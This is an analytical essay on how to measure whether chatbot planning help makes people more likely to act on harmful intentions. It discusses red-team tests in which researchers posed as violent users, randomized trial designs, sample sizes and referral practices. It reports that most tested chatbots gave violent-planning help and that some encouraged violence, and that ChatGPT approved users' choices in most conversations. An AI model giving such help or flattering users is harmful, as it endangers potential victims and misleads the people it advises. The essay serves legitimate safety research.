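In this example, the people who discussed an attack with a chatbot were six times as likely to attack as the others. But suppose the 100 attackers and their chat logs were the same, and 60,000 of the 100,000 people had discussed an attack with a chatbot instead of 20,000. The attack rate would then be 0.1% in both groups, and there would be no association. If 90,000 had, they would be only a sixth as likely to attack as the others.

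Researchers wouldn't have to find all 100,000 people. In what epidemiologists call a case-control study, they could compare the attackers with a sample of people who had similar intentions but never acted, perhaps drawn from threat assessment files. If 20% of that sample had discussed an attack with a chatbot, the comparison would be:

**odds ratio = (60/40) ÷ (20/80) = 6**

When attacks are this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates, so a study of a few hundred people could give roughly the same answer as the full table. The hard part is finding suitable people. People in threat assessment files have already alarmed somebody, and the assessors may also have stopped them.

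If the two groups in the table were otherwise alike, one could also estimate how many attackers would have acted anyway. At the 0.05% rate, 10 of the 20,000 people who talked to a chatbot would have attacked without it, which leaves 50 extra attacks. But real groups would probably differ in how determined they were to begin with.

Van Rootselaar's history shows how hard it is to answer this question from a single case. Mother Jones reports that she had been suicidal, had been hospitalized involuntarily, and had immersed herself in violent and extremist material online. The police had once taken guns from her home and later returned them. Someone with that history might have attacked without a chatbot, or might have needed only a little encouragement.

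We can learn more from threat assessors than from court cases, because assessors meet people before any attack. Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in the field, and several believe that chatbots speed up violent thinking and planning. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, described people putting together in minutes an action plan they couldn't have made by themselves. She is describing capability uplift, though that could also make people more likely to act.

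Another assessor had seen about half a dozen recent cases in which getting technical information from a chatbot gave insecure people "a feeling of power". If he is right, facts can also encourage people. An experiment that gave everyone the same facts would then miss part of the effect, unless the feeling came from talking to the chatbot rather than from the facts. But these assessors see only people who have worried someone. One experienced practitioner also told the magazine that individual cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence.

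### Ten chatbots and no attackers

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published tests of ten popular chatbots. According to Security Management, researchers posed as users interested in violence and worked through scenarios including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The researchers included cues, such as racist language, that a chatbot could have used to recognise the danger.

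Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

These tests measure compliance, or how often a chatbot gives help it should refuse. They are good evidence that many chatbots' safeguards were weak in early 2026. However, they don't measure whether the help was better than what a web search would find, and some of it, such as a map of a school campus, may not have been.

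CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the report showed how quickly someone with only "a vague impulse" could get a detailed plan they could act on. The tests support part of this claim, since the chatbots produced the details quickly. But the researchers had no violent impulse, and nobody measured whether reading such a plan makes someone with a violent impulse more likely to act.

Claude's discouraging replies could have made a real user reconsider or annoyed them into trying another chatbot, and we can't tell from the tests which is more common.

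### Conversations that deter or expose

A chatbot could also prevent violence, by talking someone out of it or by revealing their intentions before they act. The cases above wouldn't show whether chatbots sometimes talk people out of attacks, because a person who drops the idea after a conversation doesn't appear in a court file and has no reason to tell anyone. The lack of known examples of deterrence and the existence of terrible cases are therefore both weak evidence of how often chatbots prevent or cause violence.

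There is better evidence on whether chatbots expose attackers' intentions. Attackers often reveal what they intend to do beforehand, which threat assessors call leakage, and a long conversation with a chatbot gives them many more chances to do so. About eight months before Van Rootselaar's attack, OpenAI's system flagged her to staff who could have told the police.

Banning her may have been worse than doing nothing, if it led her to use an account that OpenAI wasn't watching. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's risk. A referral to the police might not have prevented the attack either, since local police already knew about some of her worrying behaviour.

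OpenAI has since apologised for not alerting the police and loosened its criteria for referrals. It told the Canadian government that it can now refer someone who hasn't discussed the "target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that it would refer Van Rootselaar's first account if it found it today. Those three details are roughly what makes a plan specific, so under the old standard a person who asked a chatbot for help with a full plan would have been easier to report than one who only described violent scenes. Planning help could therefore increase both the chance of an attempt and the chance of stopping it.

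OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is many more than the known attacks might suggest. It amounts to more than two a day, but only about one for every four million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many referrals involved people planning violence, how many led to police contact, and how many were false alarms.

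False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have violent conversations with a chatbot and 10 of them will attack someone. A system that flags 90% of the future attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag 9 attackers and about 100 other people. A visit from the police could frighten or humiliate someone who was never going to hurt anybody. If people learn that their conversations may be reported, some may also stop confiding in a chatbot that would have encouraged them to get help.

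Governments are requesting more user data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. Investigators evidently find chat logs increasingly useful, but these totals don't measure whether AI help makes people more likely to act on harmful intentions. They cover every kind of investigation, and investigators often request the logs after a crime.

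In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond more cautiously when a user's recent conversations contain warning signs of violence. The company could learn something about deterrence by tracking what those users do next on its own service, but it can't follow them to another chatbot. It may not see every conversation on ChatGPT either, because more than 9 million people use it through business plans whose terms largely keep OpenAI from reading what they write. Most of the half-dozen cases that the assessor described to Mother Jones involved a risk of violence at work.

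## How a misuse evaluation could measure follow-through

A randomised trial can estimate how people would have behaved on average without a chatbot's help, which chat logs can't show. But it can only detect an effect on follow-through if participants are free to do nothing, and misuse trials rarely allow that.

Vaccaro and colleagues have set out a detailed plan for these trials, which would compare people using ordinary tools such as web search, people using an AI model, and the model alone. Their uplift ratio, U, is performance with AI divided by performance without it. The model's solo score helps to interpret U. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, they may just be passing on its answers.

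### What the uplift ratio misses

Imagine that 1,000 people have received unfair parking fines and know how to appeal. Without AI, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. With a chatbot that helps them plan when to do it, 200 appeal and 120 win, so the number of wins doubles. But in a trial that required everyone to write an appeal, 60% would win with or without the chatbot, so U would be 1.

The full change depends on two ratios:

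**change in successful acts ≈ B × U**

B is the share of people who try when they have AI help, divided by the share who try when they don't. In this example it is 2. When researchers make everyone try, B is 1 in the trial, whatever it would be outside it. The formula is approximate because people who need help to get started may also succeed less often.

Researchers could instead define performance as the share of all 1,000 people who win, including those who never appeal. U would then be 2, but researchers couldn't tell from it whether the AI had taught people something or got them to appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to explain why AI improves performance. They suggest that it might supply missing information, speed up the work or propose new approaches, and that list should also include getting people to start.

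They also recommend making trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a U of 5 as an example. That threshold is far too high for follow-through. If the share of people who act on a harmful intention rose from 2% to 3%, attempts would increase by 50%, but B would be only 1.5.

Risk analysts could use a measurement of B. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes "efficacy uplift", an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks. The nine cybersecurity experts who made estimates for that study disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no such limit. But it also suggests that these models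 most need data on the attempt rate.

### A trial that holds information constant

To measure behavioural uplift, researchers need to vary the planning help while giving everyone the same facts. They could do it like this:

1. Recruit people who each have a harmless goal that takes some effort and that they have been putting off, such as finishing an online course, contesting a fine or asking for a pay rise. Everyone rates how much they want to achieve their goal.
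2. Write a fact sheet for each person, with everything a plan would need, such as deadlines, costs and opening hours.
3. Randomly assign people to one of four groups.
4. Leave them to it for eight weeks, and record what they do.

| Group | What people get in addition to the facts |
|---|---|
| Facts only | Nothing |
| Own plan | A prompt to write an if-then plan |
| AI plan | An if-then plan written by an AI |
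| AI plan with check-ins | An AI-written plan, and a message from the AI every few days asking how it is going |

People need to choose their goals before the researchers assign them to groups, because an AI can change what people aim for. In the career-coach trial by Schimpf and colleagues, 40.3% of the goals people set with the coach had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13.2% of those set without support and 10.6% of those set with the questionnaire. The groups were therefore making progress towards rather different goals.

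Holding information constant is the hardest part, since an AI can easily include a useful tip in a plan. Schimpf and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared five chatbots. They instructed the one that gave feedback not to offer examples or suggestions, and to summarise people's goals without adding anything new. They needed more than ten rounds of testing to develop the chatbots and check that they differed only in the intended ways. In a trial of follow-through, raters could also compare each AI plan with the fact sheet and remove anything extra before the participant saw it. The AI could use its check-ins to move a missed step to another day, but not to solve a technical problem. These restrictions would make it less helpful than a real chatbot, but they are needed to isolate the effect of planning.

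Each comparison between groups then measures something different. In the invented results below, 50% of the facts-only group start on their goal, compared with 57% of the own-plan group, 55% of the AI-plan group and 62% of the check-in group.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Own plan and facts only | The effect of being asked to plan | +7 |
| AI plan and facts only | The effect of receiving an AI's plan | +5 |
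| AI plan and own plan | The effect of having an AI write the plan instead of writing it oneself | -2 |
| Check-ins and AI plan | The effect of adding check-ins | +7 |
| Check-ins and facts only | The effect of everything together | +12 |

The bottom row is closest to what a regular chatbot user would experience, and gives a B of 62/50, or 1.24. Comparing the AI's plan with people's own plans would help settle whether feeling less ownership over AI-written goals also makes AI-written plans less effective.

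Researchers could add a fifth group that gets the same facts from a chatbot but no planning help. This would test the threat assessor's suggestion that getting information from a chatbot can itself make people feel powerful.

The trial would also have to pay people differently from most misuse trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. For human uplift studies, it recommends an hourly wage with bonuses for reaching milestones, so that volunteers are about as motivated as a persistent attacker. That makes sense for finding out what a determined person could do. But in a trial of follow-through, bonuses would hide the effect of planning help on whether people act, so it would be better to pay everyone the same amount for answering surveys, even if they had done nothing about their goal.

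### Starting, persisting, finishing and quality

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends taking several measurements at key points in a task. For follow-through, there are four worth keeping apart:

| Measure | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Starting | Whether people take an agreed first step, and how soon |
| Persisting | How many steps they complete, and whether they carry on after a setback |
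| Finishing | Whether they reach the goal within eight weeks |
| Quality | How good the result is, according to graders who don't know which group it came from |

Planning help could affect whether people start and whether they finish differently. For example, a plan might get many people to start without helping them finish, while check-ins might mostly help people who have already started.

Average quality scores can mislead, because only people who finish have a result to grade. For example, 40 of 100 people might finish without AI and score 7 out of 10 on average. With AI, the same 40 might finish with the same scores, along with 20 others who score 5.5. The average would fall to 6.5, even though the AI made nobody's work worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many people in each group, including those who don't finish, reach a given standard.

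They also need evidence of what people did, because people's accounts of AI advice can be misleading. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people in one experiment said they had followed an AI's advice on matters such as health and careers after talking with it for 20 minutes. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect when real money was at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT rated its advice much more highly than others rated a human adviser's (d = 0.89). Yet they offered £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The choice took only a few minutes, so the experiment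 provides little evidence about persistence, but it does show that people can be impressed by advice that has no detectable effect on what they do.

People who give up on a goal may also stop answering surveys, which would leave a trial without data on the people who didn't follow through. Schimpf and colleagues' final analysis of the career-coach trial included only 62.5% of the people they had randomly assigned. Course records, receipts or copies of submitted forms would help, particularly if participants agreed at the start to let researchers collect them automatically.

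### Cheating as a stand-in for wrongdoing

Finishing an online course involves no wrongdoing, so researchers also need a task that people might hesitate over because it is wrong. Small-stakes cheating is probably the closest they can ethically get to a harmful act. They could also use the die-roll task from the delegation experiments to test the effect of planning help on cheating.

Participants might report ten die rolls a day for two weeks, with honest reports earning about 35 cents a day. Before anyone received help, participants would set a daily earnings target. Someone who chose 55 cents would almost certainly have to lie to reach it regularly, so researchers could identify an intention to cheat from the target without asking for a confession. Everyone would get the same rules and the same information about how closely the reports were checked. Some would then get an if-then plan for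 reaching their target. The plan might include a reminder of the target after a low roll, without telling anyone to lie.

A second task would offer the same money for honest work, such as sorting numbers. If plans helped people reach their targets in the honest task but not in the dishonest one, that would count against the idea that planning works equally well for good and bad goals. If plans helped equally in both tasks, the argument for behavioural uplift would be much stronger.

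The money could come from a charity's share, so that cheating would harm someone, and the researchers could repay the charity afterwards. But participants would still be risking almost nothing, because nobody goes to prison for misreporting a die roll and few people would feel very guilty about 20 cents.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends on how common the behaviour is and how large an effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect, counting differences in either direction. With those choices, the formula is roughly:

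**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of people who act without the help and p₂ is the share who act with it. If the help raises follow-through from 50% to 60%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388.

| Act without help | Act with help | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
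| 50% | 60% | 0.22 | About 390 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 0.10 | About 1,900 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 0.24 | About 1,500 |
| 2% | 3% | 0.23 | About 3,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.22 | Nearly 8 million |

The effect size is almost the same in every row except the second, but the rarity of the behaviour changes. Rarity matters because most people in a trial of a rare act provide almost no information. The 5% row matches the share of people who cheated at dice when they reported their own rolls.

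In the bottom row, a trial with two groups would need almost 16 million people, about 200 of whom would commit the harm. Even if researchers could recruit that many, no ethics committee would let them help half the participants plan the harm. Trials therefore can't measure rare harms directly. A trial of people who already hold a harmful intention could be smaller, because they presumably act on it more often than 1 in 100,000, but it would be no more ethical.

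A trial of harmless goals is feasible, but it would have to be larger than most human uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running one, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial could reliably detect a rise in follow-through from 50% to about 75%, which is an effect size (d) of about 0.6. A trial that small would usually miss the effects found in the large field trials of planning, which were 0.2 or less.

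Stricter standards would require even more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, and would allow only a 0.5% chance of one for a new claim about cause and effect. Meeting both standards would take about 970 people per group to tell 50% from 60%, or nearly 3,900 for all four groups.

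A study that finds no clear effect may also have missed a real one. If 390 people per group produced a difference of 3 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from -4 to 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers who want to claim an AI is safe should have to set a limit in advance and show that any effect is smaller. The result in this example would meet a limit of 15 points but not one of 10.

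### Borrowed chatbots and moving baselines

The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several ways AI makes randomised trials harder to run. People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phone, whereas those in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. Bonuses make using one more tempting. Paying people only for their survey answers would reduce the temptation, but they would still want to achieve their own goals, and asking a chatbot for a plan is now ordinary.

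This contamination makes the effect look smaller. If AI help raises follow-through from 50% to 60%, and 30% of the control group secretly get equally good help, the control group's rate will be 53%. The apparent effect shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the researchers need about 780 people per group to detect it instead of 390. Some studies have given participants restricted laptops, which can work for an afternoon in a laboratory but not for eight weeks of daily life. A more practical idea from the interviews is an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay.

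A control group "without AI" is also becoming difficult to define. McCaslin and colleagues note that some studies try to limit the control group to something like the internet of 2023, because search engines now include AI answers. That baseline helps measure the total effect of AI, but someone contemplating harm today can use the current internet. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about how much the model adds to what people already use.

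Both baselines are worth keeping. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each change looks small because researchers compare each model only with the previous one. If five successive models each raised follow-through by 3 points, trials with 390 people per group would probably miss every increase, and nobody would notice the 15-point total. Including a facts-only group in every trial would let researchers detect the total, as long as they could still keep that group away from AI.

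Companies can also change a model during a study without telling anyone. One interviewee described seeing many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. In an eight-week trial, people who joined in the first week could have used a different version of the model from those who joined in the last. Researchers would need the company to keep one version available throughout.

Participants will know that they are talking to an AI, so some of the effect may come from what they expect it to do. That part of the effect is unwanted in a trial of capability, but it may be part of what researchers want to measure in a trial of follow-through, since people who use a chatbot to plan something harmful will have expectations too.

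### Scoring the planning separately from the facts

Trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, but evaluators can quickly score what a model writes. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests already separate information from practical materials. A further set of scores could cover the features that might make someone more likely to act:

| Feature of the reply | Example for someone appealing against a parking fine |
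|---|---|
| Facts | Says where to find the form |
| Cue | Suggests opening the form after dinner on Thursday |
| Response to an obstacle | Suggests skipping any question that causes a delay and coming back to it |
| Encouragement | Tells the person that they are in the right and can do it |
| Check-in | Offers to ask on Friday whether they have sent the appeal |
| Reason to reconsider | Asks whether the appeal is worth the trouble |

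An evaluator could score each feature from 0 to 2. Separate scores would matter most when a model withholds facts but helps in other ways. For example, a model might refuse to answer any technical questions from a man who wants revenge on a former colleague, but still ask him every few days how his plan is going. That model would pass a test that only checks for forbidden information.

Maier and colleagues offer a template for the scoring. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, code every conversation in their donation experiment, while a research assistant independently coded 10% of them. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, and dropped the five features that scored below 0.60. This is a sensible check, but the 10% sample contained only about 30 conversations. A feature that occurs in one conversation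 in a hundred would probably not appear in it, so evaluators looking for rare kinds of encouragement would need to add more conversations likely to contain them to the sample.

The same experiment shows why evaluators should score whole conversations. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it advised real people and suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It also explicitly or implicitly approved of what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model that discourages a harmful plan in reply to a single test question might become more accommodating over an hour of conversation with someone who feels wronged.

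Nobody yet knows which of these features change behaviour, and researchers can't tell from chat logs alone because of confounding. Schimpf and colleagues suggest experiments that vary one feature of a conversation at a time to find out which ones make people feel accountable. If such an experiment found that check-ins raised follow-through but encouragement didn't, evaluators could give check-ins more weight.

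### Outages and staged changes

Researchers can also study real behaviour through natural experiments, in which people lose or gain access to an AI for reasons unrelated to their intentions. When a chatbot goes down for three hours, for instance, they can compare what happens in those hours with the same hours in other weeks.

An outage is of little use for studying rare violence. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 1 in 100,000 of them attacks someone each year, that is about 1,000 attacks a year, or one every nine hours. Even if a three-hour outage prevented every attack, researchers would expect it to reduce the total by only about a third of an attack. They could learn more from an outage about common offences such as online harassment, where there may be thousands of cases an hour. But an outage removes facts, planning and encouragement at once, and people can switch to another chatbot.

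Staged product changes are more promising. Companies often introduce a feature to some users before others, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers this an underused opportunity. If a company added reminders and check-ins for a randomly chosen half of its users, both halves would have access to the same facts. The largest services have enough users to fill two groups of 8 million.

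A company can see its users' conversations but not whether they committed crimes. To find out, someone would have to search the police records of 16 million people for about 200 offenders, and nearly all of those people would be innocent and unaware of the search. It would be less intrusive for a national statistics office to match the records and publish only the totals, but people could still reasonably object to anyone linking their private conversations to police files for research.

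Comparing crime totals between regions would avoid linking names, but it would dilute the effect because many people in a region wouldn't use the new feature. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which only 17% of the patients offered a chatbot used it. The estimated effect on the patients who used it was roughly five times the average effect on everyone offered it. With the same take-up, researchers would need more than 200 million people per group to detect the rise from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000. Natural experiments can therefore help measure follow-through on fairly common harms, and on harmless goals that people pursue inside the service, but probably not on murder.

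### Whether harmless goals predict harmful acts

A trial about parking fines may not reveal anything about violence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to test such proxy tasks. They describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the knowledge it takes and how easily others could detect it, and use these to calculate how similar two tasks are. Before relying on a proxy for a dangerous task, researchers would check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks.

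The method can't yet settle the question. Vaccaro and colleagues ask in one place that a proxy account for more than 25% of the variance in the tasks it is meant to predict, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6%. In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. But they chose the formula's constants for illustration, and with those constants even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance.

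The list of 18 numbers also leaves out much of what matters for follow-through, including how much people want the outcome, whether they think it is wrong, and how afraid they are of being punished. A routine chore could match a crime perfectly on knowledge and complexity.

Researchers could instead test whether the effect of planning changes as people become more reluctant to pursue the goal. They might start with chores that people forget, then test things people are nervous about, such as asking for a pay rise, and finally cheating on a die roll. If planning raised follow-through by 10 points for chores, 5 for nerve-racking goals and 0 for cheating, it would be hard to argue that planning makes people violent. If the effect stayed at 10 points throughout, evaluators would have more reason to worry, although cheating on a die roll is very different from assaulting someone.

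Either result would be useful, even though it wouldn't give a precise figure for violence. In Murray and colleagues' method, experts estimating the number of attackers are supposed to consider whether AI would entice new ones. A trial of follow-through would give them evidence about people to use alongside benchmark scores.

### Whether the research could teach better coaching for harm

Research that shows which features of a conversation get people to act would also show how to build a chatbot that does this well. Such a chatbot might be useful to someone recruiting for a violent group, or to a scammer who wants to keep a partner from backing out.

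Much of this knowledge is already public. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on if-then plans, and companies that sell coaching apps have a strong incentive to find out what keeps people going. A trial with harmless goals would add fairly little to what a recruiter could learn from a self-help book. Specific details are more dangerous, such as the exact instructions that made one chatbot much more effective than another, or examples of harmful conversations that scored high for planning.

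Researchers can publish the size of an effect without publishing those details. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register where researchers file their plans before a study and independent experts review them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give sensitive material to an independent body, which can then confirm publicly that it has seen the evidence. But withholding details prevents other scientists from checking the work themselves, as Epoch AI found when Anthropic kept its grading rubric private. Researchers could publish nearly everything from trials with harmless goals, where there is little reason for secrecy, but some secrecy is probably justified for scored conversations about violence or fraud.
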